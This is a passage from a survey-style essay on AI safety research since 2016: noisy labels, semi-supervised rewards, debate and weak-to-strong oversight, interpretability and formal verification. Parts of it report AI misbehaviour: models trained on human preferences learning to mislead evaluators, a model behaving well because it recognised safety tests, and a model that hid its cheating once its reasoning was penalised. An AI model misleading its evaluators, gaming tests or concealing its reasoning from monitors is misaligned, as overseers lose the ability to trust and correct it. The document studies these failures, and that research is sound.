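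Their correction takes the median of many estimates of each rule's accuracy. With ten rules, engineers can estimate one rule's accuracy from 36 different pairs of the others. If one of the others is a near-copy of that rule, the eight pairs that include it are misleading, but the median of all 36 estimates is still sound. In a test on real data, the correction raised a score that balances missed cases against false alarms from 64.8 to 68.1, while an equal amount of correctly labelled data gave 71.8. The correction fails when shared mistakes are common, which is the situation Steinhardt worried about.

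### Rewards on one episode in ten

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" considered labels that are hard to obtain, rather than labels that are wrong. Amodei and colleagues proposed an "extremely simple experiment" to test semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to balance a pole on a moving cart but sees its reward on only a random 10 per cent of episodes. An agent that learned only from those episodes would have about 100 to use after 1,000 episodes. A better agent would also use the others, for example to learn how the cart moves, or would learn to predict the missing rewards from the ones it had seen. The experiment would test whether such an agent could learn nearly as fast as one that sees every reward.

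They expected success on the cart and suggested moving on to Atari games. In these games, an agent might ask for its reward only at informative moments, such as when an enemy ship blows up, and infer its other rewards from the score on the screen. Researchers could then make the test harder by letting the agent alter the displayed score without altering the real one.

The cart-pole test seems never to have been published in that form. Within months, Finn, Yu and colleagues published similar work in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2016). They credited Christiano and Amodei's group with the idea, and the Future of Life Institute presented their work as an answer to the scalable oversight problem. Unlike in the cart-pole test, their agent sees every reward in a few settings and none in the others, as when engineers train a car on closed courses and then send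 it out on public roads.

Their agent first learns the task in settings where it can see rewards. It then treats its own successful runs as demonstrations, infers a reward function from them much as in inverse reinforcement learning, and uses that function to keep learning in new settings where it can't see rewards. On simulated robot tasks it did better than an agent that stopped learning after the first stage, and better than one that simply extrapolated the known rewards. This is good evidence that experience without rewards is useful. It is weaker evidence that an agent can learn from few rewards, because this one could practise without limit in the settings with rewards.

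*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020; first presented at a 2016 workshop) studies an agent that incurs a penalty each time it looks at its reward, which it receives whether or not it looks. Over $n$ choices, the worst-case loss from not knowing the best option grows like $n^{2/3}$, compared with $n^{1/2}$ when looking carries no penalty. For 10,000 choices, ignoring constants, that is about 464 compared with 100. An agent that considers only the next look tends to stop looking too early, because a single observation rarely changes which option seems best. Krueger and colleagues tested several rules of thumb, but only on very small problems such as a four-by-four grid.

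Later work made the setting more general. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) describes agents that see their rewards through a monitor. In one example, the agent can press a button to turn the monitor on, but is penalized for doing so. It has to press the button to find out where the reward is, but once it knows, its best policy is to collect the reward with the monitor off. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) adds rewards that the agent can never see and addresses how it should act in the worst case.

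In *Which Rewards Matter?*, Chaudhari, Thomas and colleagues (2025) asked which rewards are most worth collecting when feedback is limited. The most valuable ones lay along the best route to the goal or helped the agent get back on course after a mistake. Finding them can take many evaluations. To choose 10 situations out of 100, a full search would compare about 17 trillion sets. Adding one situation at a time takes at most 1,000 evaluations and often comes close to the best set, but each evaluation measures how well a trained agent really performs, which is the kind of judgment that was already scarce.

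In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (2020), Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm with only a limited number of human annotations and came close to the results of training on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues' 2017 comparison method also met the spirit of the original test, since it too needed few human judgments.

### The same test on language models

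The closest recent equivalent comes from training language models to solve maths problems. Usually, the model attempts each problem several times and gets a reward for each attempt whose final answer matches the known one. When nobody has supplied the answer, developers can instead reward the attempts that give the most common answer. Suppose five of eight attempts give 12 and three give 15. If the right answer is 15, training still rewards 12, so the model gives that wrong answer more often in later attempts.

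*TraPO* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a few known answers to limit this. It tracks how the success rate on each problem changes during training. For problems without known answers, it instead tracks the share of attempts that agree with the majority answer. Of these problems, the model learns only from those where that share changes in a similar way to the success rate on problems with known answers.

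| Training problems | Average accuracy on six maths tests |
|---|---|
| 45,000 without answers, best earlier method | 38.3% |
| 1,000 with answers | 39.4% |
| 1,000 with answers and 3,000 without, TraPO | 42.6% |

Simply adding problems without answers to the 1,000 with answers raised accuracy by only 0.6 points over using the 1,000 alone. TraPO, using 4,000 problems with answers and 12,000 without, beat a model trained on 45,000 with answers. Yang and colleagues describe this as using 10 per cent of the labels, although a quarter of the problems in their mix had answers.

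The headline results, however, come from one model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Rulin Shao and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* (2025) that this model gained about 21 points on a standard maths test from random rewards and about 29 from correct ones, and that other families of models did not benefit in this way. Some of the gains that seem to show efficient use of labels may therefore come from existing ability that almost any training would have brought out.

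Other groups use a model as the judge. *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (Shen, Tu and Wang, 2026) rewards a student model according to the probability that a judge model assigns to a single word when it assesses the student's reasoning. With a strong judge, this worked about as well as rewards based on known answers, and combining the two improved accuracy by 5 to 10 per cent on several reasoning tasks. *Scaling LLM Reasoning from Minimal Labels* (2026) trains a small classifier on a few labelled examples to identify sound reasoning, and matches the accuracy of training on 10 to 15 times as much labelled data.

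So the hope of 2016 has largely come true for maths, where a few correct labels help a lot. But correct answers in maths are easy to define and check. These experiments don't show what happens when the few trusted labels are mistaken, or when no human can supply them.

### Delegation and debate

Amodei and colleagues had also suggested delegation. A top-level agent receives rare rewards for large goals, splits each goal into parts, and hands them to sub-agents, whose rewards it provides. They noted in passing that sub-agents might then fail to serve the top-level agent's goals, just as that agent might fail to serve people's goals.

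In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Jan Leike and colleagues proposed delegating part of the work of evaluation to AI assistants. In their method, *recursive reward modelling*, people train assistants on tasks they can judge, then use those assistants to help judge harder tasks. Someone assessing a novel written by an AI, for instance, might use one assistant to summarise the plot and another to check for contradictions. OpenAI tried a related approach on whole books in 2021. A model summarised short passages and then summarised the summaries, so that people could judge each step without reading the book. Errors can accumulate, because a mistake in an early assistant affects every judgment that relies on it.

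In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, which would make honesty the best strategy. In their first experiment, the judge was a program given only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified the digit correctly 59.4 per cent of the time when the pixels were chosen at random, and 88.9 per cent of the time when two debaters, one honest and one not, took turns choosing them.

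Debate between language models also helped judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues. The debaters could read a story and quote from it, while the judge had to choose between two answers to a question about it without reading it. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time with a debate and 60 per cent without one. Weaker language models acting as judges were right 76 per cent of the time with a debate and 48 per cent without one.

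The debaters' advantage in this design was access to a text. For powerful AI, the advantage that matters is skill, and the evidence that debate helps in that case is weaker. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks in 2024, including maths and coding. Debate consistently did better than having a single adviser argue for an answer assigned at random. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but gave mixed results otherwise.

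*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels, Tegmark and two colleagues, measured how oversight weakens as the gap in ability grows. They treated oversight as a contest and rated both sides on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player 400 points behind is expected to score about 9 per cent. At that gap, the overseer won 51.7 per cent of the time in debate, but only 13.5 per cent in the deception game Mafia, 10 per cent when looking for hidden flaws in code and 9.4 per cent in a war game. Debate gave the best result, but an overseer that misses nearly half of the false claims offers little protection.

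Long arguments are a further problem for debate. If a dishonest debater hides one error among 1,000 plausible steps and the honest debater can't find it, a judge who checks one step at random has a 0.1 per cent chance of catching it. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed a protocol for such cases. One system splits a claim into smaller claims, and the other only has to estimate how probable each of them is. They proved that an honest debater can win without far more computing power than its opponent, as long as the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. The proof also assumes that the human judge gets the simplest questions right.

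### Weak supervisors and strong students

*Weak-to-strong generalisation* asks what happens if a supervisor's labels are simply worse than what the student could do. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the test in 2023, using a small model in place of the human. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained the large model on correct labels to find its ceiling. The *performance gap recovered* is

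$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 72 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered $12/20$, or 60 per cent, of the gap.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its labels came from a model of roughly GPT-2's ability. Adding a training term that encouraged the student to keep its confident answers when they contradicted the labels raised this to nearly 80 per cent. On the task closest to real oversight, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer, the student recovered only about a tenth of the gap.

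A student can outdo its supervisor because random mistakes are hard to imitate, but it can easily copy systematic ones. Burns and colleagues warned that human mistakes may be especially easy for language models to copy, since the models have learned from so much human writing. Measuring the ceiling on the student's performance also requires correct labels, which researchers will lack for the tasks on which people really are the weak supervisors.

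Charikar, Steinhardt's co-author in 2016, returned to the theory in 2024 with Chirag Pabbaraju and Kirankumar Shiragur. Let $f_w$ be the supervisor's answers, $f_s$ the student's and $f^*$ the correct ones. For problems with numerical answers, and with enough data, they showed that

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f_s-f^*)^2\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[(f_w-f^*)^2\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[(f_s-f_w)^2\big]$$

If the supervisor's average squared error is 0.40 and the student's average squared disagreement with the supervisor is 0.15, the student's error is at most 0.25. Engineers can measure the disagreement without any correct labels, so this is another guarantee in the spirit of the essay. It requires that the student can represent the correct answers and can learn any average of two functions it can learn. It guarantees no improvement over the supervisor when the student copies every mistake, because the disagreement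 is then zero.

### Training today and the missing guarantee

Developers now combine human comparisons and written constitutions with automatic marking of maths and code. Yang and colleagues credit DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, with pioneering automatic marking to train reasoning models. AI systems also help the human judges. In 2024 OpenAI trained a model to criticise code, and its trainers preferred the model's criticisms to human ones in 63 per cent of cases with naturally occurring bugs. Developers' published accounts of how they train their models do not include debate as a standard step.

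Mistaken supervision remains a practical problem. Steinhardt co-wrote *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), a study in which people had only a few minutes to judge each answer. Training on human preferences made the model better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 per cent on questions about long texts and by 18.3 per cent on programming problems. More feedback of the same kind would strengthen this effect instead of averaging it out.

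In 2016 Taylor et al. sought one of the most ambitious guarantees, that "after a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes". They cited a precedent from 2008, the "knows what it knows" framework. Suppose exactly one of 100 candidate rules is right. The system answers only when all the remaining rules agree and otherwise asks a person. It never makes a mistake, because the correct rule is always among those that agree, and it asks at most 99 questions, because each reply eliminates at least one rule. But a wrong reply can eliminate the correct rule, and the guarantee also fails if the correct rule was never among the candidates.

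Current attempts at formal guarantees have similar requirements. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* describes Bengio's plan to train a network to estimate the probability that a statement is true, given a context and all the available data. The hidden variables would be statements in ordinary language, so that people could understand them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, from Bengio's nonprofit LawZero, gives formal arguments for the accuracy and safety of such a predictor. Even an accurate estimate of what people approve of would not show whether they are right to approve of it.

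Scalable oversight is an established research program, with standard tests, competing protocols and teams at several large developers. Semi-supervised reinforcement learning remains a smaller academic subject, but its central idea is now used to train reasoning models. Steinhardt also asked for a theory, and researchers, including him, have proved theorems toward it. These theorems all assume either at least one reliable source or mistakes that follow a known pattern. Nobody has shown that either condition holds for human values, and work on that part of the problem has stalled.

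## Models whose reasoning cannot be seen

People who judge a system only by its answers can be misled by convincing but wrong ones, so it would help to see how the system reached them. *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems* discusses opacity as a defect of learned models, as a catastrophic risk and, under the heading of transparency, as a research project.

Steinhardt's example of the risk was the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. He blamed the opacity of automated trading. But a report by US regulators traced much of the selling to a rule in one fund's program, which was to sell 75,000 futures contracts at 9 per cent of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, whatever the price. Other programs began passing the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the fund's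 program sold faster. The rule was easy to understand, but people failed to predict how the many programs would interact. In his own list, Steinhardt puts that problem under "poorly understood", not "opaque".

Steinhardt also wrote that if an AI's decision-making is transparent, it should be "relatively easy" to ensure that its impact is positive. He did not define transparency, but he mentioned Christiano's "advisor games" as a possible way to make the idea precise.

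"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) mentions transparency in one line, in a list of six related problems. Two of the four works cited there are by Olah, who was already making pictures of what neural networks learn. Amodei and colleagues say that a thorough overview of all six topics is beyond the paper's scope and that work on them is urgent and promising, but they don't explain why they left out transparency in particular. They may have done so because opacity makes accidents harder to foresee and explain but isn't itself an accident. The paper does suggest training agents for "goal transparency", so that an observer can tell from an agent's actions what it is trying to do.

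By 2025 Amodei, the paper's first author and by then the head of Anthropic, gave the subject far more weight. He wrote that looking inside models might let developers systematically block attempts to get around the models' safeguards. He added that opacity is a legal barrier in some uses, such as mortgage decisions, where the law requires an explanation.

### Shortcuts in vision networks

A LessWrong reader asked Steinhardt in 2015 whether useful models could be transparent. A transparent program for recognising animals might describe every possible object, pose, light source and camera, then work out which combination produced the photograph. The reader thought such a program would be hopelessly slow, and noted that neural networks had far outperformed rough versions of it. Networks rely on shortcuts, such as recognising a leopard by its spots, and sometimes mistake a leopard-print sofa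 for the animal. The reader suggested that any system that recognises images this well might have to be a huge collection of such shortcuts.

In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues published tests showing that the reader was right about texture. They used images that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When a standard network's answer matched one of the two, it matched the texture 78 per cent of the time, while people's answers matched the shape 96 per cent of the time. After the researchers retrained the network on photographs repainted in random artistic styles, its answers matched the shape 81 per cent of the time. This particular shortcut came from the training data and was avoidable.

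Researchers can also look at the shortcuts directly, using *feature visualisation*. They pick one neuron, a unit that produces a single number $h(x)$ for an image $x$, and start from random noise. They then work out which small changes to the pixels would raise that number, make them, and repeat:

$$x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\nabla_x h(x)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of each change. After many rounds the noise turns into a picture of what the neuron responds to. Next, they read the connections between neurons, looking for small groups that together do a recognisable job. They call such a group a *circuit*.

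Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues used both methods on InceptionV1, an image network from Google, and published the results in *Zoom In* (2020). One neuron detects cars by combining detectors for windows and wheels, and it responds to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. Others detect curves at particular angles. To check the curve detectors, the team rotated artificial curves and found that each detector's response weakened as the next one's grew. They also looked at photographs that activated the neurons weakly as well as strongly. Cammarata and others later used what they had learned from the connections to write a small network by hand that detects curves in the same way.

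So even if a network is a huge collection of heuristics, people can still read at least some of them, such as "windows above wheels". But the objection was about whole systems, and InceptionV1 had many neurons that no one could interpret. The best known of these responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

### Sparse autoencoders

The leading explanation for such neurons was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores them in overlapping combinations. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* illustrates this with neurons 1 and 2 firing together for "cat", 1 and 3 for "chair", and 2 and 3 for "bread". With 512 neurons, there are $512\times 511/2=130{,}816$ such pairs. The code becomes ambiguous when too many concepts occur at once. If neurons 1, 2 and 3 are all active, the input might contain a cat and a chair, or a cat and some bread.

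A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that tries to undo the overlap. It takes the list of a model's activations at one point, $\mathbf x$, and expresses it using a much longer list of *features*, $\mathbf f$, most of which should be zero:

$$\mathbf f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(\mathbf x-\mathbf b_{\text{pre}})+\mathbf b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat{\mathbf x}=W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathbf f+\mathbf b_{\text{pre}}$$

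ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and $\hat{\mathbf x}$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of the original activations. In the classic version, training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offsets $\mathbf b$ to minimise

$$\lVert\mathbf x-\hat{\mathbf x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the use of features. With $\lambda=0.1$, a perfect reconstruction from 30 features of strength 1 has a loss of 3. A slightly inaccurate one, with a squared error of 0.5 and three features of strength 4, has a loss of $0.5+1.2=1.7$. Training therefore favours the reconstruction with fewer features, and researchers hope that each feature will match one concept.

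In 2024 Anthropic researchers used an autoencoder to extract millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet. One was active when text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge or an image showed it. To check that the feature affected the model's behaviour and didn't just coincide with the topic, they fixed it at ten times its normal maximum. The model then described itself as the bridge. This shows that the feature can make the model talk about the bridge, but not that the autoencoder found all the model's concepts, or the ones that matter for safety.

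Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested that in 2025. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted to detect harmful requests to a chat model, including requests disguised in ways that were absent from the detector's training data. They compared autoencoder features with a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of the raw activations with weights learned from labelled examples. They had expected a handful of meaningful features to work better than the probe on new disguises.

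The probe was nearly perfect, even on the new disguises. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training examples. A combination of about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but clearly worse on new ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A probe that used the reconstruction $\hat{\mathbf x}$ instead of $\mathbf x$ also did worse, which suggests the autoencoder had discarded relevant information.

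Smith and colleagues did find the features useful for one thing, quickly exposing accidental clues in the data, such as brackets at the end of prompts from one source. They removed these clues before the comparison, and doing so may have helped the probe. The result also doesn't show whether the autoencoder missed the concept of harmful intent or the model has no single such concept. But other groups also had disappointing results. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes apparent gains that disappeared whenever the researchers found a strong simple method to compare with.

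DeepMind's team cut back its research on sparse autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced a broader move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" towards problems where they could measure progress. Work on sparse autoencoders continues elsewhere. For instance, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) presents a version that averages over a whole turn of a conversation.

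### Steinhardt's return and Transluce

Steinhardt came back to transparency through reverse-engineering. In 2023, he and Neel Nanda, who later led DeepMind's change of direction, published a study with three colleagues of a small network that had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. For 100 and 20, the answer is 7. They found that the network places the numbers $a$ and $b$ on a circle and scores each possible answer $c$ by

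$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

for a few whole numbers $k$. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right remainder. To check this, the researchers removed the activity that did not fit the formula, and the network still worked. When they removed the activity that did fit, it failed. So people could fully understand a learned algorithm, though it was a tiny one that no programmer would have written.

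In 2024 Steinhardt, by then a professor at Berkeley, founded the nonprofit Transluce with Sarah Schwettmann to build open tools for understanding AI systems. Transluce used AI to describe every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model. In an early demonstration, the model incorrectly ranked 9.11 above 9.8. Transluce's tool showed activity in neurons related to Bible verses, where 9:11 comes after 9:8, and switching those neurons off made correct answers more common.

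Transluce has also worked on *circuit tracing*, the search for the chain of internal steps behind a particular answer. In an example Anthropic had published in 2025, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model first activated features for Texas and then produced "Austin". When the researchers swapped in features for California, the answer became "Sacramento". Their method relied on a separately trained replacement for part of the model, and this replacement only approximates the original.

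Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, did without the replacement's features and traced the model's own neurons. Steinhardt and Schwettmann are co-authors. Their main test was grammatical agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". The procedure has four steps:

1. Measure the preference $m$, the model's score for "are" minus its score for "is".
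2. Give each neuron a score of $\Delta v\times\partial m/\partial v$, where $\Delta v$ is how much its activation changes between "The parents" and "The parent", and the derivative estimates how much the neuron affects $m$. To get a cleaner estimate, Arora and colleagues calculate the derivative with the model's curved operations replaced by straight-line ones.
3. Keep the neurons with the highest scores. These form the circuit $C$.
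4. Set every other neuron to its average activation and see how much of the preference survives.

The last step gives a score for *faithfulness*:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $M$ is the whole model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every neuron set to its average. If the preference is 4.0 in the whole model, 0.5 with every neuron averaged and 3.8 with only the circuit intact, faithfulness is $3.3/3.5$, or about 94 per cent. Arora and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, averaging only the circuit, to see whether the preference vanished.

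About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results on both tests, although the model has about 459,000 at every word. The researchers checked this in the original model rather than the simplified one, using sentences they had not used to find the circuits. Earlier studies had made neurons look worse by measuring them after a step that mixes their outputs. Measuring them before that step made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

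Arora and colleagues also reproduced the Dallas result in Llama, where small sets of neurons handled the step from city to state and changing them changed the answer. This is a short example of the serial reasoning that Steinhardt expected to be hard to make transparent. But it has only two steps, and the researchers knew in advance what those steps should be, whereas nobody knows this when a model fails unexpectedly in a long task.

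### The dispute over single neurons

If circuits of neurons are this small, the neurons may be more meaningful than most researchers had thought. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its own evidence. Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped find the circuit that researchers used to introduce the idea of superposition in 2020. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread across dog neurons, and later neurons could recover it from them. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers it.

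Cammarata blames the confusing late layers of InceptionV1 on its architecture and on weak tools. In a model with the same size and training data but newer architectural features, 99 to 100 per cent of neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of neurons have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately, while 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

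The 90 per cent figure depends heavily on what counts as one job. One neuron began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy", and finally responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as one concept that has branched out, but a stricter judge might count two or three. Cammarata calls the estimate preliminary and warns against treating it as precise.

Goodfire's technical companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that in one model, keeping only the strongest 7.8 per cent of the selected neurons at each word raised the prediction error by just 2.9 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models. But within the Gemma 3 family, the number of neurons needed to keep the rise in error that small grew about twentyfold as the models got larger,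 although the share needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent. The larger models in that family therefore have more neurons to read for every word, even if all of them are readable.

Older networks may also differ. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an early image network, combinations of neurons gave more complete and understandable explanations than single neurons. This is compatible with Cammarata's view that architecture matters, but it is evidence against treating neurons as the natural unit in every network.

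Anthropic tested the case against neurons differently in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which looked at what a neuron does to the model's output as well as what activates it. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to a running total that later layers use as input. One neuron in Llama is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases, the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John".

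They read such effects with the J-lens, a technique that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to show which concepts a model is ready to put into words. The J-lens estimates the average effect of small changes at one layer on what comes later, across many positions in many texts. Some positions give very noisy estimates, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) grouped similar activations in *Circuits Updates* and discarded the groups that gave poor readings.

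Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at the same moment in about 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that most kept roughly the same meaning. Their finding is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts at different times. They also confirmed part of the older view, because making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, although most of those neurons were related to the fact.

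*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports practical results similar to DeepMind's. In its tests, neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. But neurons need no training or labels, so an auditor can use them to look for behaviour that nobody has thought to label.

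### Whether transparency makes an AI easy to fix

Steinhardt's claim about transparency is easiest to defend as a comparison with testing models only from outside. By looking inside models, developers have found faults they would probably have missed otherwise. Nanda began his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with an example from Anthropic's safety tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the model often wrote that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, the model misbehaved more, so its good results had partly depended on recognising the tests.

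A newer method, from *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions pointed to cases in which the model had recognised a test without saying so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction, not truthful descriptions, so the researchers confirmed their findings by other methods.

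Shone and Dunlap looked inside models that developers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the training methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Their inspection revealed this failure but did not supply a method that works.

Using a model's reasoning to correct its behaviour can also make that reasoning less informative. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people a partial view of the steps in between. In a 2025 experiment at OpenAI, researchers penalised a model whenever its written reasoning mentioned cheating. With enough of this training, the model kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. Developers can avoid this by using the reasoning only to detect problems, but then they have to fix the problems some other way.

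Written reasoning may be getting less informative even without such penalties. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

A readable decision process is not necessarily a good one. An AI-controlled car blocked an on-ramp because its objective was average speed, which is about as transparent as an objective can be. In Anthropic's hacking incidents, investigators could read what the models wrote and at first trusted it too much. Transparency removes one obstacle, but people still have to predict what a system's reasoning will lead to in the world and agree on what would count as a positive impact.

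Interpretability is now a research program, with shared benchmarks, competing methods and a regular place in pre-release audits. The goal of understanding a whole model is more contested. Goodfire's researchers think it has become much more realistic. Lindsey reports that Anthropic's team, which had pursued it for years, now puts more effort into catching misbehaviour that models do not put into words and tracing its causes.

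## Specifications, proofs and separable parts

A mathematical proof could cover every case at once, not just the cases people examine when they look inside a model. Steinhardt had doubted in 2013 that proof-based methods would scale to human-level AI, but he still included formal specification and verification among the research projects in *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*. This work involves stating in mathematical language how a system should behave, then proving that it behaves that way.

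For a program that sorts numbers, the first half takes one line. If the input is $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the output $y_1,\dots,y_n$ must satisfy

$$y_1\le y_2\le\dots\le y_n\quad\text{and}\quad y \text{ is a rearrangement of } x$$

Even here it is easy to slip. Without the second condition, a program that always returns a list of zeros would pass.

Steinhardt's harder example was speech transcription. Even if a program transcribed speech almost perfectly, he wrote, it was unclear what sort of specification language could express that fact. The program's input is a long list of air-pressure measurements, and the right output is whatever the speaker said. "Ice cream" and "I scream" can sound nearly the same, so the measurements alone may not be enough to tell which is correct. People also disagree about whether a transcript should keep every "um". Steinhardt claimed only that nobody knew how to write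 a formal statement, not that writing one was impossible.

That summer Léon Bottou of Facebook AI Research made the same distinction in a conference talk, *Two big challenges in machine learning* (Bottou, 2015). He compared asking whether a drawn shape is all in one piece with asking whether it looks like a mouse. Being all in one piece has a mathematical definition, so a programmer can write an algorithm to check for it and prove the algorithm correct. Looking like a mouse has no such definition, so programmers have to rely on rough rules or on learning from examples.

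In August 2015 Steinhardt discussed verification in an interview with Muehlhauser that was mainly about computer security and AI-guided attacks. According to Open Philanthropy's published notes, he thought computer scientists could verify only specific, low-level requirements, or *contracts*. For example, they could prove that a number stays within a certain range or that an algorithm cannot read information it is not supposed to access. They lacked the mathematical tools to state complicated contracts about the real world.

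Attackers could already get around the simple contracts through "side channels", routes that the proof does not cover. Suppose a program provably never reveals a password, but takes slightly longer to reject a guess when more of its letters are right. An attacker can work out the password one letter at a time by timing the rejections precisely. The proof is still valid, but its description of the program does not include time. Steinhardt expected this problem to grow as systems interacted more with the world, because it would become harder to know which details a description could safely omit.

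He thought that how to state complex contracts was under-researched, and that other researchers would follow if someone developed new approaches. The notes end with a list of people and projects to contact, including Bottou and Lean, a program in which people write proofs for a computer to check.

### Why learned models are hard to separate

Contracts also let engineers divide a large system into parts that can be changed separately. For example, anyone can replace a sorting routine with a faster one that meets the same contract. The "monolithic" models in Steinhardt's essay cannot be divided this way.

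His phrase for the result, "Changing Anything Changes Everything", came from the workshop paper *Machine Learning*, by the Google engineers Sculley, Davydov and colleagues (2014). The paper used the idea of *technical debt*, in which a quick solution saves a team time at first but requires more maintenance later. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues, expanded the argument and connected it to specification. Developers use machine learning precisely when they cannot express the desired behaviour in ordinary software logic, and the same difficulty tends to leave the learned model without a contract. Specification and monolithic models, which Steinhardt listed separately, are largely the same problem.

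Sculley and colleagues describe how an improvement to one part can damage another. Suppose a sensor reads two degrees too high, and a model that uses its readings has learned to compensate. If an engineer repairs the sensor, the model's predictions become two degrees too low.

Combining several models does not avoid this. Suppose three programs vote on each handwritten digit, and each is wrong on a different 10 per cent of the images. At least two are right every time, so the vote is never wrong. An engineer then improves the first program until it is wrong on only 5 per cent of the images, but the second program is also wrong on all of those. The accuracy of the vote falls from 100 to 95 per cent, even though the first program's accuracy has risen from 90 to 95 per cent.

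Parts can also affect each other through the people who use them, even when the teams responsible for them work competently and never touch each other's code. In an example from Bottou's talk, a red team chooses which items a website recommends, and occasionally shows random ones to find out whether users like them. A blue team chooses the fonts, and its model learns that users seldom click on the random items and shows them in smaller type, so users click on them even less. The red team concludes that its experiments find nothing worthwhile and cuts them back.

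"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" brought the essay's two items together in its passage on machine learning with contracts, which cites both Bottou's talk and the 2014 paper. Besides partially specified models, Amodei and colleagues suggested two ways to get better contracts. *Model repair* alters a trained model until it has a desired safety property. *Reachability analysis* lets a system act freely as long as a cautious backup controller could still bring it to safety. They also praised a successful effort to formally verify the US aircraft collision avoidance system, but added that such verification was often not feasible for modern machine learning.

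### A certificate for handwritten digits

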